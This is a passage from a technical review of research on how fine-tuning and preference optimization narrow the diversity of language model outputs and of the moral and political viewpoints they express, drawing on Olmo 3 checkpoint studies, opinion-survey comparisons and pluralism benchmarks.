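Real fine-tuning can also make a model narrower than its data. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes this to two processes, "ignorance" and "forgetting". Suppose an SFT dataset contains ten similar dilemmas, and the example answers recommend telling the truth in nine and lying in one. Ignorance occurs when the model overfits the dominant pattern and recommends lying in less than a tenth of its samples. Forgetting is the loss of a reply that the base model sometimes gave but that no example contains, such as changing the subject. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned several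 model families, including three that had completed only pretraining (OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B), and found that SFT alone narrowed the output. Their evidence for the two processes is less direct, since it comes mainly from a modified loss that targets both and preserves more variety.

One of their main datasets was Alpaca, whose answers came from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. The same complication affects most SFT on teacher answers. If preference training had already narrowed the teacher, the student inherits that narrowing during SFT, before any preference training of its own. A loss of diversity at SFT may therefore have started with preference optimization of the teacher.

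Two experiments varied the source of the fine-tuning text. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), the linguistic entropy of Llama 2 7B's output kept falling over repeated rounds of fine-tuning on AI-generated documents, but fine-tuning on human-written documents caused no such decline. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety, though repeated training on generated text is a harsher test than training a student model once on a stronger model's output. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), which is closer to ordinary practice, found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's output.

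### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

The most detailed stage-by-stage study is by Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. The checkpoints are the base model and three lines of further training:

- The Think line learns to reason at length before answering. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
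- The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT data are about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, with the reasoning removed. It then goes through the same kinds of DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The six RL-Zero models apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

Averaged over all tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT. It lost another 4 percentage points during DPO, then regained 4 during reinforcement learning. The Instruct line lost 38, 23 and 5 points in the same three stages. The table shows the share remaining after each stage.

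| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Sampling settings explain little of the loss. All models used a temperature of 0.6, which lowered the base model's semantic diversity by about 11 percent compared with its recommended settings. The published losses are therefore slightly smaller than they would have been if the base model had used those settings.

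Instruct-SFT is 38 points less diverse than the base model, but it was trained from Think-SFT, which had already lost 62 points. The second round of SFT therefore restored 24 points, and DPO then removed almost exactly that amount. This shows that SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it. Broader data may have taught the model new kinds of answer, or retraining on any different data may restore some diversity to a collapsed model. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

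The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the change at each stage, in points of the base model's diversity. PRISM contains conversations about values and contested subjects, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, XSum is a summarization task, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
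| PRISM | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| XSum | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

In the Instruct line, DPO caused the largest drop in diversity on only six of the 15 tasks. On PRISM and on stories, where variety matters most, most of the loss in both lines had occurred by the end of SFT. Instruct-SFT was less varied than Think-SFT on IFEval (following precise instructions) and WildBench (real user requests), although Karouzos and colleagues describe Think-SFT's greater loss as uniform across tasks.

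DPO removed little diversity from the Think line partly because there was little left to remove. It removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity and 37 percent of Instruct's, a difference that is smaller than the raw points suggest but still large. The researchers propose that in a collapsed model the chosen and rejected answers both lie near the most likely answer, which makes DPO's updates small. That would fit a method that samples its own pairs, but these pairs came from prepared datasets, so their answers don't become more alike as the model narrows. The two lines also used different preference pairs, since Instruct's data added multi-turn conversations and the GPT-judged pairs.

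### Varied wording, fewer meanings

On PRISM, as on stories, responses became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. Between the base model and the final Think model, the lexical score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 and the semantic score fell from 0.41 to 0.09. On GSM8K, however, the lexical score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.32.

Some of the increase may come from the base model repeating itself within answers. The lexical measure pools all 16 answers, so this repetition lowers the score even if the answers differ from each other. At the base model's recommended settings, its PRISM score was 0.38 instead of 0.24. The final models still scored much higher, so the temperature accounts for only part of the change.

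On the logical measure, a score above 1 means that the classifier found more contradiction than entailment between answers. On PRISM, which covers contested subjects, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. Think's answers had become very similar in embedding space but still contradicted one another. The score doesn't show whether those contradictions reflect a range of positions or simple inconsistency.

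### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss of diversity is not a problem. To separate it from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity among the correct answers also falls, the model is giving fewer kinds of correct answer.

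By their estimate, real narrowing accounts for 83 percent of the loss on IFEval, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and, on the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval, 38 percent and under 10 percent respectively. The exact shares are uncertain, because subtracting the averages they publish for the base and final Think models gives about 65 percent for MBPP and 70 percent for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

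The method probably understates narrowing on hard tasks. It needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, and a weak base model produces them mostly on easy problems, which may have only one obvious solution. Its correct answers therefore look more uniform than they would if it could also solve harder problems. The result also depends on how diversity is measured. A comparison of the syntax trees of correct MBPP programs showed diversity falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model.

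Real narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful, because it helps only if the samples differ. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent. The Think model was far more accurate on a single attempt, at about 93 percent, but majority voting added just 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, majority voting lowered accuracy for nearly every model, since a model whose most likely answer is a popular misconception will keep repeating it.

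*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* also finds that the loss occurs during SFT. As a model is fine-tuned on reasoning tasks, it becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts falls quickly, and reinforcement learning does not restore that chance. The Olmo 3 results only partly fit this pattern. With 16 attempts, every checkpoint solved 94 to 97 percent of the GSM8K problems, and the final Think model solved 60 percent of the geometry problems, compared with 50 percent for the base model. A model can therefore lose much of its semantic diversity and still find a correct answer in 16 attempts.

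### Reasoning and chat templates

The Think and Instruct lines differ in format as well as data, since only Think models write a chain of thought before answering. That reasoning could lead every sample to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They measured only the final answers, both with and without reasoning.

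The paper reports that diversity did not recover on any task. Its figures support this for most tasks, but on summarization diversity roughly doubled. The table measures the final Think model's quality by win rate against reference summaries for the first three tasks, win rate against the base model for PRISM, and accuracy for GSM8K.

| Task | Diversity with reasoning | Diversity without | Quality with reasoning | Quality without |
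|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 0.10 | 94% | 89% |
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 0.05 | 93% | 75% |

The summaries became more varied but also much worse, so some of the extra variety is probably error. On PRISM and GSM8K the answers stayed as uniform as before, which is good evidence that the narrowing there is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning. The test doesn't show whether the rest of the chat format matters.

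A chat template is a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. SFT examples normally use it, so the model sees the same markers before every answer it learns. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) compared templated prompts with the bare instruction on five instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Output was less varied with the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, semantic diversity on short story completions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The effect also appeared in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had no preference training.

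Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only some of the variety. The models seem to respond more to the general structure of a conversation than to particular tokens. With the template, their next-token predictions also had lower entropy from early in the reply, so the range of likely continuations narrowed sooner.

The template may itself reduce diversity, or it may only activate what SFT taught, in which case a model without it would simply behave more like its base version. Yun and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on one dataset with and without the template.

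| Template in training | Template in use | WritingPrompts diversity | ROCStories diversity | Natural Questions diversity | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Yes | No | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 16% |
| No | No | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 31% |

Removing the template only at inference halved the instruction-following score, as the switch explanation predicts. But the model trained and run without a template followed instructions as well as the standard one and gave more varied answers. Both were trained on the same data, so the format itself must have contributed to the loss of diversity. The effect varied widely by task. It was small on ROCStories and reversed on book recommendations, where the standard templated model gave the most varied answers of the three. The comparison covers only one small model, and the published diversity results don't include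 its base version, so the template's share of the total diversity loss can't be calculated from them.

### Studies that find the largest drop later

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion after testing two earlier models in the same family, OLMo 7B 0724 and OLMo 2 7B. They had every checkpoint write 50 stories for each of 53 Reddit story prompts, each of which also had 50 human stories. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, DPO most strongly, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed little.

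Differences in training data could explain the disagreement. Both earlier models predate DeepSeek-R1, so neither learned from its reasoning traces, and SFT may have left more variety in them for DPO to remove. The task can't explain it, because Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from the same story dataset and found that DPO removed only 6 to 9 points.

DPO's especially steep drop appeared on Recall and MAUVE, which compare the generated stories with human ones. Variety declined more gradually from stage to stage on the measures that compare a model's stories only with each other. Recall is the share of human stories that fall close to some generated story in embedding space. It would therefore fall if DPO moved all of a model's stories away from the style of Reddit writers, even if the stories remained as different from each other as before. MAUVE also mixes quality with diversity. Each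 generated story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, so the 50 samples did not share exactly the same prompt. This may have hidden some of the loss of diversity at SFT.

Karouzos and colleagues cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* as evidence that the reward step causes the loss of diversity in creative tasks. That study trained its own series of models in a controlled set-up. It measured next-token variety separately from output variety, so part of the disagreement about which stage is decisive may come from how diversity is measured.

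Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence against blaming SFT alone in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already finished post-training, and asked it to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. It named more than a tenth of them Astrid. They then applied DPO using pairs in which the chosen answer was correctly formatted and the rejected one was not. This reward favoured no particular name, but DPO still made the invented people less varied, especially when the model generated new pairs during training. Preference optimization can therefore narrow a model that is already narrow, even when the preferences concern something else. However, the set-up was unusually prone to collapse because all the training used a single prompt.

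### Separating the data from the method

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data shapes when and how sharply diversity falls. Their evidence is an association across two training lines that also differ in teachers, use of reasoning, preference pairs and starting points, any of which could explain why the largest drop occurs at different stages. Instruct's data may also be less broad than described if breadth depends on teachers whose outputs differ, since its named teachers all come from OpenAI.

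The researchers advise developers who value variety to draw SFT answers from many models. Their results give this limited support, since the Think line kept 38 percent of the base model's diversity, while the Instruct line, which had more varied sources, kept 34 percent. They suggest that the data affect how diversity falls to its minimum, while the training algorithm determines how low that minimum is. But the two lines may have ended at similar levels because both passed through Think-SFT.

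The RL-Zero models don't settle the question either. They kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity, but their rewards were mostly for mathematics, code and instruction following, so they don't test preference optimization. They also changed much less in training. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

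The smallest useful additional experiment would be to train the Olmo 3 base model directly on the Instruct SFT data. If the model kept about 62 percent of its diversity, the starting point would matter little, and the comparison between the two lines would be much more convincing. If it kept far more, Think-SFT must have caused a lasting loss of diversity.

A full experiment would vary data and method separately. Researchers would take one base model and one set of prompts, and collect answers from a single teacher model, from several dissimilar teacher models and from many people, matched for length, format and number. After SFT on each set, they would train each resulting model further in two ways, with DPO on the same preference pairs and with SFT on only the chosen answers from those pairs. If DPO reduced all the models to the same level of diversity and further SFT did not, the preference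 objective would be the cause. If further SFT narrowed them just as much, the cause would be the chosen answers. If the models trained on many people's answers stayed more varied after DPO, the choice of SFT data would affect the diversity users see in the finished assistant as well as when diversity is lost.

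## What happens to moral and political viewpoints

The Think version of Olmo 3 7B lost 78 percent of its base model's semantic diversity on the PRISM conversations about values. The diversity score compares sentence vectors, so it can't show whether the model stopped expressing some moral views. To find out, researchers have to sort the answers by what they recommend and why.

### Wording, reasons and verdicts

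Replies to the question about the brother in prison can differ in their verdict (tell the mother the truth or spare her), in the reason they give (she has a right to know, or she would feel betrayed if she found out) and in their wording. Entropy divides in the same way:

H(text) = H(verdict) + H(reason | verdict) + H(wording | verdict, reason)

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle term is the average variety of reasons among replies with the same verdict. The three terms can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model recommends the truth and the lie equally often, gives two equally common reasons for each, and phrases each reason in four equally common ways. It has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 equally likely replies. An assistant that always recommends the truth for the same reason, in 16 equally common phrasings, also has 16 equally likely replies. Both models produce the same number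 of distinct texts, although the assistant has lost one of the two verdicts and three of the four reasons.

Whether losing variety in verdicts or in reasons matters more depends on the use. Someone simulating a vote only needs verdicts in the right proportions, but a person asking for advice may learn more from an unfamiliar reason for the same verdict than from the opposite verdict without a reason.

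### Three standards for restored variety

A method that claims to restore moral variety could aim for the base model's distribution of answers, a human population's distribution, or the range of reasonable views. These aims can conflict. Suppose the base model recommends telling the truth in 80 percent of samples, 40 percent of people in a survey would tell the truth, and both options are reasonable. If a new training method lowers an assistant's rate of recommending the truth from 100 percent to 50 percent, its distance from the survey falls from 60 points to 10, but its distance from the base model rises from 20 points to 30. If the assistant instead gives one answer that presents both options fairly, it covers the reasonable range but matches neither distribution.

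The base model's distribution is the easiest to measure, since it requires no survey, but an 80/20 split in it is poor evidence that 80 percent of people hold the more common view. Sorensen and colleagues argue that training on next-token prediction encourages a model to give each answer as often as internet users write it, which is a reason to expect some resemblance to human opinion. However, one prolific poster can contribute more text than a thousand people who never write about the subject, and novelists invent opinions for their characters. The wording of a prompt also affects whose writing the model continues.

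A survey avoids these problems, but its results are not necessarily a good target for a model. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that studies comparing models with public opinion do not argue that the distribution of human opinion is neutral.

According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the range of reasonable views also depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and how researchers handled disagreement among those judges. The paper suggests letting this reference set vary between groups of people, which avoids assuming one universally accepted list.

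### Opinion surveys before and after training

Researchers first compared base and aligned models on opinion surveys in 2023. Sorensen et al. recount that Santurkar et al. gave Jurassic and GPT-3 models questions from a Pew Research Center panel and found that the aligned versions resembled the US public less than the base versions did. Durmus et al. used surveys from many countries and found that aligned models concentrated probability on a few options where people's answers were spread out, but did not test base models.

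Sorensen and colleagues then tested LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 models themselves, measuring how far the models' answers were from people's with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. After alignment, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.43 to 0.56 for LLaMA 2 7B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. On a personality questionnaire, the aligned GPT-3 model was closer to people than its supposed base model, though the researchers could not confirm that the aligned model was trained from it. These tests compare models only before and after the whole alignment process, so they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimization.

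Later work showed that the effect depends on how much people disagree. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas. On their scale, 0 is as good as a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match with people's answers. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed and lowered them where people disagreed most. The benefit disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 76 to 24 split on a question with two options.

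However, Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Their result therefore concerns how well a tuned model describes disagreement, and the change in method may explain some of the difference between the base and tuned models.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about economics. In one test, each model answered repeatedly as a survey participant. In the other, it directly predicted the percentage of people who chose each answer. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human results, which measures how far probability would have to move along the ordered answer scale to match them. Lower is better.

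| Model family | Sampled answers: base | Sampled answers: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The post-trained models gave less representative answers even at a sampling temperature of 1.5, yet two of the three were clearly better at stating what people think. Post-training evidently does not erase a model's information about disagreement. But it did exaggerate the differences between simulated groups such as Democrats and Republicans, bringing the groups closer to stereotypes. These differences were about twice as large as in the human data, compared with about 70 percent as large in the base models.

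The base models were far from perfect samples of the public. They beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons on a measure that ignores the order of the options.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of its training into Tulu 3 to find where the change occurs. Each checkpoint received descriptions of respondents from 12 countries and answered World Values Survey questions as those people. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base model, 0.59 after SFT, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the change came at SFT, and DPO slightly reversed it. Ziaei always used the model's most likely answer, so the ratio measures variety between simulated people, not between repeated samples.

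SFT reduced Tulu 3's average error in predicting each respondent's answer from 1.12 to 0.93 points on the answer scale, so some of the base model's extra spread was error. But SFT also increased the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers across the population from 0.52 to 0.71.

Prediction itself also tends to reduce the spread of answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found the same narrowing in ordinary supervised models, and suggests that predicting a person's answer from limited information pulls guesses towards the population average. In the same study, removing safety alignment raised the variance ratio from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3, so alignment doesn't narrow every model's answers.

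A model whose answers have the right overall spread might still not resemble a population. A 60/40 split could come from people with settled opinions or from one undecided person who changes their answer each time. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, separated these cases by comparing variation within simulated individuals with variation across the simulated population. They tested ten open models on associations between words and colours and on judgments of which concepts are alike. In the colour task, aligned models had about as much diversity between individuals as their unaligned counterparts, or less, except for Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature. No model reached the human level. Neither task involved moral questions, so the study is more direct evidence of a general loss of conceptual diversity than of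 a loss of moral views.

### When training sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts* (2025, revised 2026), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked models' moral and political stances throughout training. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They drew 550 questions from PRISM that call for a value judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on each topic.

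SFT quickly shifted the model's average stance, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the share of neutral responses by 38 percentage points, and most of the change occurred in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

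Preference optimization on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the averages less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the shifts as minimal, but some were substantial. The table gives the changes in percentage points after training on UltraFeedback. SimPO is a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
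| Abortion, neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration, support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate action, support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

The neutral share fell in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost share went to support. With DPO, much of it went to opposition, so the balance between support and opposition did not always become more one-sided.

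The researchers attribute the generally small shifts to the datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers usually express similar values and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the formula for the optimum, which leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two verdicts unchanged when they earn equal rewards. An 80/20 split among people therefore becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers only if the training data includes comparisons between the two verdicts.

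To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly changed the model in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. A smaller β allowed larger shifts under PPO. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's stance considerably, but the result depends on the data, the algorithm and the model's earlier stance.

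These averages don't measure how varied a model's answers are to any one question. Suppose a topic has only two questions, and training has this effect:

| | Support on question 1 | Support on question 2 | Average support | Effective verdicts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| After | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

The average can stay at 50 percent while all disagreement between samples disappears. It can also move without any change in entropy, as when a 60/40 split becomes 40/60 and the average shifts by 20 points. Bhatia and colleagues show when a model acquires its overall leanings. They would have to report the entropy of the five answers to each question before averaging to show when it loses minority verdicts. Even then, five answers would give only a rough estimate.

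### Verdicts and values compared with people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral judgments with people's, dilemma by dilemma. The study took 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved acceptably. Ten models from six developers judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and gave a reason each time.

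The models matched people well only where people agreed. Across all dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. In the dilemmas that divided people most, the difference was about 34 points. If people split evenly, a 34-point difference means the model gives the same verdict in 84 percent of samples. Drawing verdicts from all the models reduced the average difference only to 22 points, which suggests the models mostly lean the same way.

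Near-unanimous models would produce this pattern whatever the cause of their near-unanimity. A model that always gave the majority verdict would differ from people by 10 percentage points when 90 percent of them agreed, and by 50 points when they split evenly.

The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 categories. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, so the models' explanations used familiar human values, but far more often than people's did. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's. Some considerations that people raised, such as inclusivity and communication, rarely appeared in the models' explanations.

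The gap between assistants and people could come from pretraining on web text, SFT or preference optimization, or from comparing one model with thousands of Reddit users. The models also read versions of the dilemmas that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to disguise their origin, while people had judged the original posts. To attribute the gap to preference optimization, researchers would need to put the same dilemmas to the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model. The success of Dynamic Moral Profiling, the prompting method the researchers proposed as a remedy, doesn't show what caused the gap either.

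### Several views in one answer

Some of the variety lost between answers may now appear within individual answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base model Llama 2 7B with its Chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. They drew five answers to each question and used GPT-4 to classify them as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The Chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five answers to a question usually had the same classification. Its answers were also about eleven times as long.

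Lake and colleagues used a separate set of 50 open-ended questions to look for useful material that the Chat model had dropped. When a base model's answer contained something missing from the Chat answer, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer as unhelpful. They conclude that alignment mostly removes poor content and combines the remaining useful content into one answer.

That reading is plausible for common views, but the test could easily miss rare ones. If the base model expresses a view in 5 percent of its answers, there is a 77 percent chance that none of five samples will contain it. GPT-4 also rated the helpfulness of whole answers, so if the base model expressed a view in a clumsy answer and the Chat model had dropped that view, the test would not count it as a loss.

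A response can also mention a view without representing it. The sentence "Some people would spare her, but honesty is the foundation of any relationship" would probably count as presenting both sides, but someone who believes in sparing the mother might not recognize their position in it.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 US participants, who wrote their views on contested questions, voted on each other's statements, and rated how well answers from eight assistants represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a model as covering a group if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. They scored each model by the share of groups it covered.

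The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored 0.35 to 0.41. An answer that satisfied just one group per question would score about 0.17, so the models typically represented more than one view but left most groups unsatisfied. The score rose to 0.69 when a group counted as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied it, which shows that different models' answers satisfied different groups.

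People in larger groups also felt left out. When the researchers weighted groups by size, the average score was 0.48, below the 0.52 that answers would earn by satisfying only the largest group on each question. Ratings may simply vary more within large groups, which makes a high average harder to reach. The study also included no base models, so a balanced answer may still represent more people than any single answer from a base model.

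Other evidence suggests that minority views fare worse when models summarize people's opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions. Every model's summaries represented the views of self-identified minorities less well than those of other participants.

Models' answers can also become less balanced once the user takes a side. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in open discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer of those claims when the user's belief was known. A child who says that honesty matters most may therefore hear less about mercy than one who asks a neutral question.

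### Decisive verdicts and similar reasons

Recent assistants often take a firm side on difficult dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 instruction-tuned models on 302 ambiguous dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it, with 60 samples per dilemma. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below one half, and newer releases from most developers tended to be below one quarter. Earlier work with the same kind of dilemmas found that models in 2023 were closer to an even split.

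A model that gives nearly the same verdict every time to one version of a dilemma can still respond to morally relevant changes. When Sauter and Schirmer added details such as a greater benefit, vivid suffering or a family connection, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

The moral reasoning in models' answers has also become uniform. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified more than 600 answers from 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Stages 5 and 6, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles, accounted for 86 percent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 percent of typical human reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

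Kasat and colleagues suggest that alignment training teaches models the language of principled reasoning. Their study can't confirm this, because it didn't compare base models with their aligned versions and found no significant effect of training type (p = 0.065). The stages of moral reasoning classify kinds of argument, so two Stage 5 answers can reach opposite verdicts. Some models gave highly principled reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better.

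Uniform reasoning could be appropriate if good moral answers are alike. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on moral dilemmas with rewards based on expert-written checklists. With Qwen on everyday dilemmas, the best reward-maximizing method scored 0.67, while FlowRL, a method designed to find varied solutions, scored 0.60. In the examples they mapped, high-scoring moral answers clustered more closely in meaning than high-scoring mathematics answers.

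The checklists reward an answer for weighing the right considerations, though, and a single thorough answer can satisfy most of them. Opposite verdicts can also appear close together on a semantic map when they discuss the same considerations. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score well on such checklists without varied answers, but not that reasonable people would reach the same verdict.

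*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that a reward can make moral answers more decisive. The researchers trained an instruction-tuned Gemma-4 4B model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical framework and judged them in pairs, and reinforcement learning favoured the winners. After training, words such as "must" and "should" were much more common under all five frameworks, and the share of answers to everyday problems that gave indirect advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent.

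On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that reversed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. Losing that kind of variety is harmless, because a verdict that depends on the order of the options doesn't express a moral view. The model also recognized ambiguity slightly more often. But it sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3), and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

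## Which causes can be removed by changing the training

If part of the training causes diversity collapse, removing it should make the model's answers more varied. An increase in variety does not by itself confirm the cause, because a method that pushes hard enough towards variety can offset a loss from any source. The most informative experiments change one part of training, keep the rest fixed, and measure what else the change makes worse.

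### Separate coefficients for entropy and the reference model

In the standard objective, β multiplies both the entropy of the trained model and its closeness to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in soft preference learning (SPL), which maximizes

E[r(y)] + α · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y)]

This α is unrelated to the weight in the typicality-bias formula. Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF. Otherwise the optimum is

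π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

so α alone determines how much training amplifies a gap in reward, and the ratio β/α determines how much the reference model counts. A matching DPO-style loss puts α in front of the trained model's log-probabilities and β in front of the reference model's, which makes the method about as cheap as DPO.

For two replies, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds raised to the power β/α, multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/α. The first factor is 1 when the reference model is evenly split between the replies, and close to 1 when β is much smaller than α. If that factor and α are both 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' proportions. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would give the majority reply when 80 percent of annotators prefer it.

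| α | β | Reference model evenly split | Reference gives majority reply 90% of the time | Reference gives minority reply 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 97% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 83% | 76% |

Slocum and colleagues say that an α of 1 recovers proportional representation, "weighted by a reference policy prior". The third row shows how much that prior can matter. Lowering β to zero would remove the reference model's influence, but it would also remove the only term that keeps the model near ordinary language. Meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sensible ones, so an entropy bonus favours them unless the reward model gives every one of them a very low score.

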